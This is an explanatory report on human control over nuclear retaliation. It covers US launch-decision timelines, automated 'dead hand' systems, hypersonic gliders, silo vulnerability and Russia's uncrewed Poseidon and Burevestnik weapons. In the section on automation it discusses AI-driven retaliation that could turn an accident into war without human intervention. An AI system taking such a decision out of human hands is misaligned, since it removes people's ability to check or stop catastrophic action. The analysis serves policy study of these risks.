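# Autonomous nuclear weapon delivery and the loss of human control over retaliation

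## Who decides on nuclear retaliation, and how much time there is

Nuclear retaliation, or a second strike, is a nuclear strike in response to a nuclear attack, or to what a government believes is one. Nuclear deterrence depends mainly on the threat of retaliation. A state might be tempted to attack if it thought it could destroy all of an enemy's nuclear forces at once, but it has far less reason to if it expects enough of them to survive for the enemy to strike back. Nuclear powers therefore work hard to ensure that they could still strike after a surprise attack, and that their rivals know this.

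People could lose control of a retaliatory nuclear strike at two points. The first is the decision to launch. A government that is short of time, or afraid that its leaders will die in the first minutes of an attack, may let a machine order retaliation when certain conditions hold. The second is after launch, if nobody can stop or turn back an uncrewed weapon. Discussions of the subject often treat the two as one problem, though a remedy for one may do nothing for the other. Both are easier to judge when compared with how a government would decide to retaliate today and how many minutes it would have to think.

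### From the first warning to the launch order

The American procedure for ordering nuclear use is unusually well documented, and *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes it from start to finish. Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and the president needs nobody's consent. The president acts through nuclear command and control (NC3), the people, procedures, sensors and communications that a government uses to decide on nuclear use and order it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) cites an estimate that American NC3 comprises 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

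Satellites with infrared sensors would react first, picking up the heat of a large rocket engine almost at once. Their data go to three headquarters: NORAD in Colorado, the air and missile warning command that the United States shares with Canada; Strategic Command in Nebraska, which runs the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center, the Pentagon's war room. Early-warning teams then have to say how confident they are that an attack is under way. Ground radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts provide a second check once the missiles are in mid-flight. Radar relies on different physics, so a fault or an odd reflection that causes a false reading in an infrared sensor is unlikely to affect a radar in the same way.

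If the warning holds up, staff connect the president to an emergency conference. The head of Strategic Command describes the threat and the options. Planners prepared most of these options long before, and a military aide carries them in a briefcase called the "football". Other advisers join if staff can reach them in time, but Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, reports that in exercises and in actual missile incidents sometimes none of them came on the line, which left the president alone with the Strategic Command chief.

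A president who chooses to strike reads out an identifying code from a card. Staff in the war room turn the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters and broadcast it to the crews of missiles, submarines and bombers. The crews compare the codes in the message with codes in their own safes, which protects against forged orders much more than against bad ones. For the land-based missiles, five crews of two officers watch over each squadron of 50, and any two crews that turn their keys can launch all 50. As Knight-Boyle points out, the missiles would still launch if the other six officers refused.

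*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) assigns a time in minutes to each of these steps for a Russian missile attack. Bruce Blair was a missile launch officer who later became a leading critic of the system. The timeline below is his own reconstruction, not an official document.

| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the rocket plume |
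| 4 | Warning teams report their first level of confidence |
| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff notify the president and call advisers |
| 9 to 10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles; warning teams confirm the attack |
| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates |
| 17 to 17.5 | The president states a choice and proves his or her identity |
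| 18 to 20 | The war room sends the order |
| 20 to 22 | Crews check the order, set targets and unlock the missiles |
| 22 to 27 | American land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | The first Russian warheads explode |

The last row determines the others. If the silos have to be empty by minute 27, and the missiles need five minutes to leave them, the crews must be ready by minute 22. Sending and checking the order takes most of the five minutes before that, so the president has to give it by about minute 17, seven minutes after the end of a briefing of at most one minute. Radar, the second, independent kind of sensor, reports between minute 10 and minute 15, so the president could spend most of the seven minutes considering a strike before radar has confirmed an attack.

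Decision time is the interval between a credible warning and the last moment at which an order can still take effect. Published figures vary a good deal. Knight-Boyle gives less than ten minutes from the president's first notification, and *Trump and the Nuclear Codes* gives fewer than ten, after a briefing of perhaps less than one. In *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, Lewis gives two to three minutes at best, because he subtracts from the half hour the time needed to establish that an attack is real. The Nuclear Threat Initiative subtracts only the time the launch takes, two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarines, and gets 28 and 18 minutes, but these have to cover the warning, the briefing and the decision together. The figures measure somewhat different things and much of the underlying detail is secret, but none of them gives a president as much as 15 minutes to think.

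### A missile from close in

The schedule above assumes a missile from the far side of the world, with a flight time of about 30 minutes. A missile from a submarine off the American coast could hit its target in about 15, according to Blair's 2018 article. The steps before the president's deliberation take ten minutes and the steps after it take another ten, so the schedule would run about five minutes longer than the flight even if the president took no time to decide.

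Staff and crews would have to hurry, and Blair gives some figures for how fast they might go. The briefing could shrink to 30 seconds, and as many as 400 missiles could leave their silos less than five minutes after the order. Add the four minutes that the warning teams need for a first assessment, and about five and a half remain for the decision. That is the generous case. It assumes that the president answers immediately and that nobody waits for further confirmation. Every minute that staff spend finding the president comes out of the five and a half, so the true figure could easily be close to zero. (Blair also writes that in some high-threat situations a president may have to decide in six minutes or less, which is about the same number.)

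A ballistic missile normally climbs high above the atmosphere and falls back. It arrives sooner if fired on a flatter path, called a "depressed trajectory", but it is less accurate and undergoes more strain and heat. In *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, Gronlund and Wright (1992) calculated what existing American and ex-Soviet submarine missiles could do on such paths, and concluded that flight times would be comparable to the time that bombers need to escape their bases, or that land-based missiles need to launch. In *Depressed Trajectories* (1982), the CIA judged that Soviet submarines were unlikely to be used this way. If Moscow wanted shorter flights, the agency thought, it might move a few submarines closer and fire on ordinary paths, which would save less time.

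### Launching on warning, or waiting

The whole schedule exists to allow launch on warning, which means launching in answer to sensor reports of an attack, before any warhead has exploded. (Officials often say "launch under attack", and writers do not use the two terms consistently.) The alternative is to wait until any warheads have landed and then retaliate with whatever is left. If the warning was a false alarm, waiting avoids starting a nuclear war. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* makes this case for waiting and rightly adds that any detonation on American soil would be a catastrophe. Launching on warning would not prevent that catastrophe, because firing American missiles does not stop warheads already in flight.

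The president's seven-minute deadline exists only so that the land-based missiles can be launched before they are destroyed in their silos. The silos' positions are fixed and known, and the missiles cannot be moved out of the way. An attacker cannot find submarines on patrol, and Blair notes that the submarines can wait months for an order. In his timeline, the American submarines start firing at minute 35 to 40, when Russian warheads have already been exploding for several minutes.

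*Trump and the Nuclear Codes* concludes that deterrence no longer needs a quick launch. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) disagree in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, the fullest defence of the present arrangement. Congress required the study, and the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre working for the Pentagon, carried it out, drawing partly on 33 interviews. They accept much of what critics say, including that the pressure to launch quickly applies mainly to silo missiles, that the submarines are highly survivable, and that a president may always decline to act. They infer that the danger is small, because a president who knows the submarines will survive has little reason to rush except in a massive attack that looks likely to disarm the country, which they consider extremely unlikely. They would still keep the option of launching quickly.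 They argue that Russia will be less inclined to try a disarming strike as long as it cannot count on destroying the silo missiles before they launch.

Critics reply by pointing to military practice more than official policy. Blair quotes General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, who said that official policy assumed the country could absorb a first wave of attacks, but that "at the operational level it was never accepted." Commanders built procedures that pushed the president towards launching before the first warhead arrived. Blair calls this "jamming" the president and says that exercises still featured it in 2018, although President Obama had told the Pentagon to rely less on launch on warning. This is compatible with Chambers and colleagues' account of what a president is free to do, because Blair is describing what the president would hear by telephone from people who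 have repeatedly rehearsed launching on warning.

Submarines that can survive an attack reduce the pressure to decide quickly only if someone will be alive to give them a valid order. Chambers and colleagues acknowledge that a president who doubted the communications system, or expected to die, might feel pressure to order a strike while it was still possible. In terms of decision time, they consider an attack on the national leadership the most worrying threat. The United States has partial answers, including airborne command posts and a legal line of succession. Governments have considered two others, which are easy to confuse.

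### Delegation, automation and the "loop"

Delegation gives subordinates authority in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. Blair writes that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated this authority extensively. According to Knight-Boyle, the last formal case seems to have been that of the NORAD commander, who until 1992 could use low-yield nuclear weapons to defend American or Canadian territory, under tight restrictions and only after repeated attempts to reach civilian leaders. Submarine crews kept the technical ability to fire without a code from outside until 1997. Robert Kehler, a retired general who once led Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officials had gradually come to see the risks of delegation as greater than the benefits. Delegation puts more people in a position to make a bad decision, but the decision is still made by a person, who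 can doubt the evidence, telephone someone, or do nothing.

Automated retaliation, or a "dead hand", removes that person. A system orders or releases the strike when set conditions are met, with little or no human decision at that moment. People decide earlier, when they choose the conditions and switch the system on, so they have to guess what the circumstances of the strike will be. The Soviet Union's Perimeter is the best-known example, though how automatic it really was is a separate question.

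Such a system does not need modern AI. Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, distinguish software that follows "if-then" rules written by people from machine learning, which finds patterns in data. A rule-based system fails when something happens that its rules don't cover, and a machine-learning system fails when it meets a situation unlike its training data. The second problem is severe for nuclear attack because there are hardly any real cases to learn from, and engineers would have to simulate much of the data. Hruby and Miller are not very worried about AI that keeps communications running or helps people weigh options, but they call automated retaliatory launch highly risky and say that states should avoid it.

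The usual terms for human control come from debates about autonomous weapons in general, and the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* defines them. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself unless a person stops it. With the human out of the loop, it acts without human approval or intervention. The American procedure has humans in the loop at several points, from the analysts who assess the warning to the officers who turn the keys.

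On Blair's timeline, the difference between "in" and "on" the loop determines what happens if the president hesitates, loses the connection, or needs more than seven minutes. Today, nothing is launched. Under an on-the-loop arrangement, a nuclear strike would go ahead unless the supervisor stopped it. The supervisor would have the same few minutes and the same incomplete evidence, but would need a reason to stop the strike rather than a reason to order it. Even so, "in the loop" is not a high standard, because a president who approves the only option offered after a 30-second briefing meets it. The five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises have all endorsed human control in some form, but they have not agreed on what it requires.

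Writers on catastrophic risks from AI took up automated retaliation from this older nuclear debate. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a widely read survey by Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, discusses it as part of a military AI race. The survey warns that states afraid of reacting more slowly than a rival could hand decisions to machines, and that a machine that retaliates on its own could turn an accident into a war before anyone had time to intervene. Launch-on-warning poses the same problem, but automated retaliation would also remove the seven minutes the president has to decide.

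### After the launch

The second point at which people can lose control is during the weapon's flight, whoever gave the order. In autonomous delivery, a nuclear weapon travels to its target with no crew and no human control after launch. Every ballistic missile already works this way. The engines of a Russian land-based missile burn for four to seven minutes in Blair's account, and the warhead coasts and falls for the rest of the half-hour flight. Knight-Boyle writes that American land- and submarine-based missiles "cannot be disarmed or recalled" once fired. A president who learned at minute 23 that the warning had been a computer fault could do nothing about the missiles that had already left. People have proposed a radio command that would destroy a missile in flight. The standard objection is that an enemy who got hold of the command could use it too.

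Unlike missiles, crewed bombers can be recalled (stopped or turned back after launch) until the crew releases its bombs or cruise missiles. Blair estimates that American bombers would need about eight hours to fly from their home bases to the borders of a target country, and the crew can receive an order to turn back throughout that time. A government can therefore launch its bombers on an uncertain warning and still change its mind.

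Minuteman missiles already fly without human control, so the lack of a crew does not in itself make a nuclear weapon more dangerous than a Minuteman. The danger could increase if the weapon flies for longer or has to do more without human direction. A missile cannot be recalled during its half-hour flight, and a weapon that travels for longer leaves more time in which a war could end, or a mistake be discovered, while the warhead is still on its way. A ballistic warhead falls towards a point that people chose before launch, whereas Hruby and Miller have in mind vehicles that steer around obstacles, loiter, or identify their own targets. They doubt that present technology can do these things reliably, especially without satellite navigation or under cyberattack, and favour a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons until the technology is better understood and proven.

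## Hypersonic glide vehicles: speed, detection and accuracy

A hypersonic glide vehicle carries a warhead. A rocket boosts it to high speed, and it then glides and manoeuvres through the upper atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. Russia has mounted one type, the Avangard, on intercontinental missiles, and China has developed its own. Cameron Tracy and David Wright concluded in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* (2021) that gliders were unlikely to shorten the time for a response by much. Even so, people often claim that these weapons arrive too fast, and with too little warning, for anyone to make a considered decision about retaliation. According to a paper for DIACC, a conference of air force chiefs, hypersonic weapons "compress decision timelines" and may add to "use-or-lose" pressure, the temptation to fire missiles before an enemy destroys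 them. The paper cites Wright and Tracy in support, despite their 2021 conclusion.

The claim conflates how fast the weapon flies, how early it can be detected, and whether it could destroy a country's retaliatory forces. The evidence differs considerably among the three.

### Avangard and the Chinese gliders in 2026

Russia announced on 27 December 2019 that its first Avangard regiment had entered service. TRT World's *Russia deploys first hypersonic nuclear-capable missiles* reported the announcement, adding that Putin had claimed a speed of 20 times the speed of sound and that senior officials had later claimed 27 times, or about 33,000 km per hour. A satellite in low orbit moves at about 28,000 km per hour. At the higher claimed speed, a vehicle would have to push itself downwards to stay in the atmosphere, so it can hardly be a gliding speed.

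Russia's Avangard force is small. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2026), the website of the arms control researcher Pavel Podvig, lists 12 Avangards, each carried alone on an old SS-19 missile. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that the second of the two regiments reportedly finished rearming in December 2023, but construction was still going on there in March 2026 and the regiment may not be fully operational. Russia also appears to be developing other gliders, such as Gradient-RV and Anchar-RV, but little is known about them beyond their names.

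Russia also has not tested the Avangard much lately. The most recent test that Podvig (2026) knows of took place in December 2018, before the first regiment entered service. In *Attempted test launch, probably of Avangard, from Dombarovskiy*, he examined the airspace warnings that Russia issued for 3 to 5 September 2026 and concluded that it had prepared an Avangard launch and then apparently cancelled it. The closed area around the launch site covered the silo used for Avangard tests but not the one used for Sarmat, a new heavy missile.

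Twelve warheads could not disarm the United States, which has as many as 400 missiles in silos alone. The weapon makes more sense as a way to get some retaliatory warheads past American defences. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that Russian officials worry about whether their nuclear forces would survive, given American advances in missile defence and long-range conventional strike.

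China is harder to assess because, according to Kristensen and colleagues, information on its nuclear forces is scarce, unreliable or both. Breaking Defense (2021) lists the DF-17, a medium-range missile, as a boost-glide weapon, and Tracy and Wright cite at least nine tests of the DF-ZF glider by 2020. The *Financial Times* later reported that China had tested a glider with a fractional orbital bombardment system, which puts a weapon into orbit and brings it down before it completes a circuit. Such a weapon could approach from the south, avoiding radars that face north. Jaganath Sankaran, a professor at the University of Texas, told the space news outlet Payload that this would be a significant political surprise but not much of a technological one, since the Soviet Union had built such a system. These sources do not establish how many Chinese gliders carry nuclear warheads in 2026.

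(Oreshnik, which Russia first fired at Ukraine in November 2024, is a ballistic missile, and Putin calls it one in TASS's *Russia gradually develops nuclear forces*, although he adds the word "hypersonic". Long-range ballistic warheads are hypersonic too.)

### How a glider flies, and how long it takes

Tracy and Wright based their model on the HTV-2, an experimental American glider, and compared it with a ballistic warhead of the same weight on the same rocket. The two flights begin in much the same way. The rocket burns out and drops off, and the glider coasts above the atmosphere under gravity alone. It then re-enters, pulls out of its dive and settles into a nearly level glide. In the model, the glide begins 10.1 minutes after launch, 3,100 km from the launch site, at an altitude of 49 km and a speed of 6.1 km per second. Near the target, the glider rolls upside down so that its lift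 pulls it towards the ground, and dives.

A glider loses speed as it flies because generating lift also creates drag. Its lift-to-drag ratio largely determines how far it can go. In *Hypersonic Boost-Glide Weapons*, Acton (2015) estimated a ratio of 2.6 for the HTV-2 from American test data. With that ratio, a glider that starts at 6 km per second loses half its speed over 6,000 km.

The glider also has to descend as it slows. At very high speed it needs less lift because the Earth's surface curves away beneath it, as it does beneath a satellite. The lift needed per kilogram is g − v²/R, where g is the acceleration of gravity, v the speed and R the distance from the Earth's centre. Lift must support about 40 per cent of the weight at 6 km per second and about 85 per cent at 3 km per second. Lift depends on the density of the air multiplied by the square of the speed, so to get about twice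 the lift at half the speed, the glider needs air about eight times as dense, which is some 15 km lower.

A ballistic missile avoids nearly all the drag that slows a glider, but its usual path is longer because it climbs more than 1,000 km before falling back. The glider's shorter route roughly makes up for its loss of speed. Tracy and Wright calculate that a glider would take about 25 minutes to fly from western Russia to the eastern United States, slightly less than a ballistic missile on its usual path and slightly more than one on a depressed trajectory. With a lighter and more realistic warhead of 500 kg, a ballistic missile could cover 8,500 km on a depressed trajectory in about 21 minutes.

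The belief that gliders halve the flight time can be traced to 2019, when the head of Strategic Command told a Senate committee that a ballistic missile takes roughly 30 minutes and that a hypersonic weapon "could be half of that", depending on its design and launch point. Tracy and Wright object that he was comparing a missile fired from Russia with a glider fired from much closer. A ballistic missile fired from the same distance as the glider would also arrive in about 15 minutes.

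The Avangards are based at Dombarovsky in the southern Urals, about 9,200 km from Washington. Extending Tracy and Wright's model of the HTV-2 to that distance, with the same drag and starting speed, gives a flight of roughly 31 minutes, because the last thousand kilometres are the slowest. A ballistic missile on its usual path would take about as long. This is only a rough figure, since the Avangard may well glide better than the HTV-2. A glider that took 25 minutes when planners expected 30 would use up five of the seven minutes that the president has to deliberate in Blair's timeline, but the Avangard would have to glide a good deal better than the HTV-2 to remove that time.

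Defense News' *In support of US hypersonic system development* (2021) objects that Tracy and Wright looked only at long-range gliders, a subset of what the Pentagon is developing. This is true, and it limits what they can say about a regional war with weapons like the DF-17. It matters less for American silos, which such a missile could not reach from China.

Once launched, a glider would probably be as hard to recall as a ballistic missile. Tracy and Wright mention that the hot, electrically charged gas around a glider might interfere with its radio link to navigation satellites, and the same gas would hinder a command to turn back.

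### What radar and satellites would see

Gliders have an advantage against ground radar because they fly lower than ballistic warheads, and the Earth's curvature hides low objects until they are closer. The maximum distance along the ground at which radar can detect an object at altitude h is R × arccos(R/(R + h)), where R is now the Earth's radius, 6,371 km. This is about 710 km for a glider at 40 km, though the slight bending of radar waves in the atmosphere can extend it to about 800 km. For a ballistic warhead at 1,000 km, it is about 3,400 km.

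These distances can be converted into minutes by assuming that the radar is next to the target. The glider's speed comes from Tracy and Wright's model, and the warhead's from an ordinary ballistic path of about 8,000 km.

| | Glider | Ballistic warhead |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 40 km | 1,000 km |
| Distance at which radar can first see it | 700–800 km | about 3,400 km |
| Average speed over the ground from there | 3.5–4 km per second | just under 5 km per second |
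| Time left before impact | 3–4 minutes | about 12 minutes |

So a glider could shorten the defender's radar warning by eight or nine minutes. A country with only ground radar would lose most of its warning. The United States and Russia, however, have had infrared satellites since the 1970s. (Tracy and Wright mention reports that China was building its own with Russian help.) A glider needs a rocket as large as any intercontinental missile's, with an exhaust plume just as bright, so the satellites would give the first warning of either weapon within a minute or so of launch.

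A glider might eliminate the independent check by radar, which Blair puts between minute 10 and minute 15. Some American radars are far enough forward that they might still detect a glider passing within 700 or 800 km, but a glider can steer around them. Radar would then confirm the attack only in the last few minutes, after the deadline for launching the silo missiles. The president would have nearly as much time to decide as before, but would have to rely on infrared evidence alone.

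Experts have long disagreed about whether satellites could also track the glider after its rocket burns out. Friction with the air heats a glider to well over 1,000 degrees, so it glows in the infrared. Tracy and Wright calculated that both generations of American warning satellites, the old Defense Support Program (DSP) and the newer Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), could detect it for most of the glide. Breaking Defense reported that the Pentagon's director of hypersonics research and several outside experts rejected the study, saying it was wrong at every step.

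Candler and Leyva (2022), in *Computational Fluid Dynamics Analysis of the Infrared Emission*, made the most detailed criticism. They simulated the airflow around the same glider and found that Tracy and Wright's temperatures implied its nose was tilted up 5.5 degrees. At that angle, its lift-to-drag ratio would be about 0.4 and it could not stay up. To reach a ratio of 2.6, it has to fly at about 14 degrees, which turns its upper surface, the side a satellite sees, away from the oncoming air and keeps it much cooler. They also faulted Tracy and Wright's heating formula, because its turbulent version was based on just two space shuttle cases. The calculated brightness of a glider at 6 km per second is given below in kilowatts per steradian (the power sent out in a given direction).

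| Satellite system | Estimated detection threshold | Tracy and Wright | Candler and Leyva |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSP | 20 | 43 | 3 |
| SBIRS | 6 | about 370 | 22 |

The correction is more than tenfold in both rows, but it changes the answer only for the old satellites. Tracy and Wright (2023) replied under the same title, *Computational Fluid Dynamics Analysis of the Infrared Emission*, accepting the new aerodynamic data as an improvement and pointing out that SBIRS would still detect the glider. They also noted that Niu and colleagues, a Chinese group using similar methods, had found about 100 kilowatts per steradian under conditions where Candler and Leyva found about 18. A difference in altitude explains part of the gap, but nobody has explained the rest.

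Both thresholds are also guesses from public sources. The one for SBIRS comes from a 2004 American Physical Society study of a hypothetical satellite with similar sensors. If the real sensors are less sensitive, a slowing glider could disappear from view well before the end of its flight. The dispute is only about tracking a glider in flight, because a rocket plume gives off more than 1,000 kilowatts per steradian and neither side doubts that the satellites would detect the launch.

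### Not knowing the target

Once its engines stop, a ballistic missile follows a path that computers can project to the point of impact. Early-warning staff can tell a president within minutes whether the warheads are heading for missile fields, bomber bases or Washington. With a glider they would know where it started and perhaps where it is, but not where it will turn. (Ballistic warheads that can manoeuvre near the target exist too. The United States has tested some, but the long-range missiles that countries have deployed are not built to do it.)

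A glider turns by rolling to one side, so that part of its lift pushes it sideways. This leaves less lift to hold it up, so it sinks into thicker air and slows down sooner. A sharp turn therefore shortens the flight, and the area the glider can still reach shrinks as it flies. At the start of the glide it can veer off by thousands of kilometres. In Tracy and Wright's model, by the time it is too dim for SBIRS, it can move at most about 200 km to the side and 400 km ahead, which leaves an area about the size of Pennsylvania. Candler and Leyva's glider is cooler, so the satellites would lose it earlier and at a higher speed, and the area would be larger.

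It is less clear how a president would respond to this uncertainty. Someone who cannot tell whether a few gliders are aimed at the silos might assume the worst and launch. But a dozen gliders could not destroy 400 silos even if all were aimed at them, so the president could also wait without risking the whole silo force. An attack on the capital is more troubling because it would take only one or two warheads, and it is the scenario that Chambers and colleagues worried about most.

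### Accuracy and the silos

Accuracy decides whether a missile in a silo survives to be fired later. A silo is a reinforced concrete tube, and a warhead has to explode close to it to destroy it. The distance at which it can do so is the lethal radius (LR). Circular error probable (CEP) is the radius around the aim point within which half of the warheads fall, so a smaller CEP means a more accurate weapon. If the misses scatter evenly around the aim point in the usual bell-shaped pattern, the chance that one warhead destroys the silo is

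P = 1 − 0.5^((LR/CEP)²)

When the lethal radius equals the CEP, P is one half, by the definition of CEP. For an illustrative lethal radius of 150 m, P is about 38 per cent with a CEP of 180 m and about 85 per cent with a CEP of 90 m.

Because the ratio is squared, halving the CEP does as much as firing four warheads instead of one. Achieving the same gain with a larger warhead would take about eight times the yield, since the lethal radius grows only with the cube root of the yield. Against 400 silos with one warhead each, the less accurate missile would leave about 247 intact and the more accurate one about 58. Two of the accurate warheads per silo would leave eight or nine. These figures assume that every missile works and that no explosion interferes with the next warhead's approach, so a real attack would destroy fewer silos.

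The formula applies to any warhead, and gliders are not inherently more accurate than other warheads. A glider can correct its course on the way down, but so can a ballistic warhead built to manoeuvre. Nobody outside Russia can check how accurate the Avangard is. The important improvements in accuracy have come mostly from better guidance on ordinary missiles.

Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that this change is undoing the basis of deterrence. States have protected their nuclear forces by hardening them, in silos for example, and by hiding them. Lieber and Press hold that accurate warheads make hardening less effective and better sensors make hiding less effective, so a state can no longer take its arsenal's survival for granted. They conclude that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons, which target an enemy's weapons rather than its cities,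 and avoid cutting its arsenal. In *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons* they add that the technology behind the leap in accuracy is widely available and within reach of Russia, China and Pakistan, among others.

The usual reply is that silos hold only part of an arsenal. Russia had 112 missiles in silos at the start of 2026, by Podvig's count, against 198 on mobile launchers and 208 on submarines. Accuracy doesn't help an attacker who doesn't know where the target is. If a launcher has moved 50 km since the last satellite picture, a CEP of 90 m is no better than one of 180 m. Lieber and Press's point about sensors partly answers this, since submarines in port and launchers in garrison are as easy to find as silos. But the attacker would also have to find nearly all the others at the same time, and be sure of having done so. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*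 records a further argument from the optimists, that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly because an attacker would still run some risk of retaliation.

### From vulnerable missiles to automatic launch

The argument that weapons like these push states towards automated retaliation goes roughly as follows. Accurate weapons make a country's missiles vulnerable, so its leaders fear losing them and prepare to launch on warning. Warning times then shrink until no person can decide quickly enough, and the leaders hand the decision to a machine.

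The first part of this argument is well supported for silos. The arithmetic above is simple, and the American launch schedule shows that a government with vulnerable silos will design its procedures around launching the missiles before the silos are hit. Russia seems to have done something similar. Kristensen and colleagues write that Russia's silo and submarine missiles can launch within minutes. Russia's 2024 doctrine lists "reliable data" on a ballistic missile attack among the conditions for nuclear use, along with data on a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or hypersonic vehicles that cross the border. The doctrine permits but does not require a launch in these cases. Analysts believe that an order from Putin also needs the signature of the defence minister or the chief of the general staff.

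Ordinary ballistic missiles made silos vulnerable decades ago, which led to launch on warning. Gliders had little to do with either development. A dozen Avangards with a flight time of about half an hour add little to the pressure to launch on warning, though large numbers of gliders based close to their targets might increase it.

The last step, from launching quickly to launching automatically, is an assumption that the work on flight times, infrared brightness and accuracy does not address. Governments that fear for their missiles can instead put more of them on submarines and trucks, or build weapons that are better at getting through defences, as Russia says it has done. Shorter warning is nevertheless the main reason given in an American proposal for automation. That reason is weaker than it looks for gliders, because an automated system would rely on the same infrared satellites as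 the president and could equally lack radar confirmation.

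## Poseidon and Burevestnik: nuclear weapons that travel for hours or days without a crew

Russia has spent years developing two nuclear weapons that, unlike gliders, are slow. Poseidon is an underwater vehicle that would cross an ocean and explode near an enemy's coast. Burevestnik is a cruise missile that would fly low for thousands of kilometres, going around air and missile defences. Neither has a crew, and each runs on a small nuclear reactor. Based on Russian figures, Burevestnik would take several hours to reach the United States from the Arctic, and Poseidon could take days.

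The risk from these weapons comes after launch, not from shortening anyone's decision time. During a two-day voyage, the government that ordered the launch has far more time to change its mind, agree to a ceasefire or lose power than it would during a missile's half-hour flight.

### What Russia claims

An ordinary torpedo carries enough fuel or battery power for a few tens of kilometres. A reactor needs no air and can run for months, so the range of a reactor-driven vehicle depends mostly on how long its machinery lasts. Nilsen (2026) reports in *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* that Poseidon is 24 m long, has a range of 10,000 km and can dive to 1,000 m.

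Honrada's *Новая российская подводная лодка с ядерными торпедами будет искать бреши* cites a 2021 Chatham House report that put Poseidon's speed at up to 70 knots. Volny's Czech article *Nosič jaderného Armageddonu* gives a range of 100 to 185 km per hour, or about 54 to 100 knots. The top figure is hard to believe without more evidence, because the power needed to push a body through water grows roughly with the cube of its speed. For a smooth hull 24 m long and 2 m across, a rough estimate is half a megawatt at 30 knots, 7 megawatts at 70 and 20 megawatts at 100. Twenty megawatts is about what drives a full-size attack submarine, and Poseidon's reactor would have to supply it from inside that 2 m hull.

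Estimates of the warhead's yield are even less certain. According to Volny, they range from 2 to 100 megatons, and nobody has confirmed any of them. The largest bomb ever exploded had a yield of about 50 megatons. In a 2015 post listed in Arms Control Wonk's *Putin’s wonder weapons*, the arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis described the weapon as apparently "very dirty", meaning that it would spread a lot of radioactive fallout. Some accounts also describe a radioactive tsunami that would flood the coast, but experts dispute whether an underwater explosion could produce one.

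Burevestnik flies like an aircraft. A normal cruise missile's jet engine burns fuel to heat air, which rushes out of the back and pushes the missile forward. In Burevestnik, a reactor heats the air instead. Focus' *Россия готовит новые испытания ядерного "Буревестника"*, a Ukrainian news report, mentions a common belief that the reactor uses an open cycle, in which outside air cools the reactor and then leaves as exhaust. This saves the weight of a sealed cooling system, but the exhaust could carry radioactive material. The United States and the Soviet Union both worked on nuclear-powered missiles during the Cold War but, according to Castanet's *Russia has tested a new nuclear-capable missile, Putin and top general say*, abandoned them as too hazardous.

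| | Poseidon | Burevestnik |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed range | 10,000 km or more | Practically unlimited |
| Speed | 54 to 100 knots, depending on the source | About 930 km per hour, from Russian test figures |
| Depth or altitude | Down to 1,000 m | "Low", with no official figure |
| Warhead | Nuclear, perhaps 2 to 100 megatons | Nuclear, yield not public |
| Launched from | The submarines Belgorod and Khabarovsk | Land |
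| Outside confirmation | The submarines exist; the weapon's performance is unconfirmed | A flight took place in October 2025; its length is unconfirmed |

### Tests, an accident and a new submarine

Russia had tested Burevestnik at least 13 times by 2019, and only two of those tests were partly successful, according to American intelligence and Western analysts cited in The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026). *Wzmożona aktywność wojskowa w Rosji. Odpalą „latający Czarnobyl”?*, a report by the Polish radio station RMF24, counts all 13 as failures. The two reports may differ only in what they call a partial success.

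In August 2019 an explosion near Nyonoksa, a village by a naval test range on the White Sea, killed two servicemen and five employees of Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company. Radiation rose temporarily in the nearby city of Severodvinsk. Russian officials never named the weapon, but the United States said it was Burevestnik. RMF24 reports that the explosion happened while a crew was recovering parts of a missile system from the sea. If so, the missile still endangered Russian personnel after its flight. Russia then moved the tests to Novaya Zemlya, a remote Arctic archipelago.

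The most important test took place there on 21 October 2025. Five days later General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff, told Putin that the missile had flown 14,000 km in about 15 hours, an average of roughly 930 km per hour, about as fast as an airliner. Russia released no footage of the flight and no data that outsiders could use to check the distance. Norwegian military intelligence later said that it had observed the test, which is good evidence that the missile flew, but the distance is still known only from Gerasimov's statement. If the missile did fly that far, the reactor must have worked, because a cruise missile of ordinary size could not carry enough fuel to go nearly that distance.

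Thord Are Iversen, a Norwegian analyst, told The Insider that he knew of no monitoring network that had detected radiation after the flights at Novaya Zemlya. He added that this did not prove the exhaust was clean, because the wind could have carried any radioactive material away from the instruments.

Putin also announced a Poseidon test in late October 2025. Nilsen quotes him as saying that a submarine launched the vehicle with a booster engine, and that its reactor started and "operated for a certain period of time". He did not say how far, fast or deep it went. The only public evidence so far is his claim that the reactor ran, which does not show that Poseidon can cross the Atlantic as it is supposed to.

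On 12 May 2026 Putin said that work on both weapons was in its "final stage", TASS reported. In October 2025 he had announced the end of Burevestnik's testing and ordered the military to prepare sites for it. But by late August 2026 Russia seemed to be preparing for more flights. Both of its Il-976 aircraft, which track missiles and record test data, had arrived at Novaya Zemlya with a radar plane, and support ships had sailed to positions on either side of the northern island. Iversen thought this was a rehearsal. There appear to be no public reports of a flight since.

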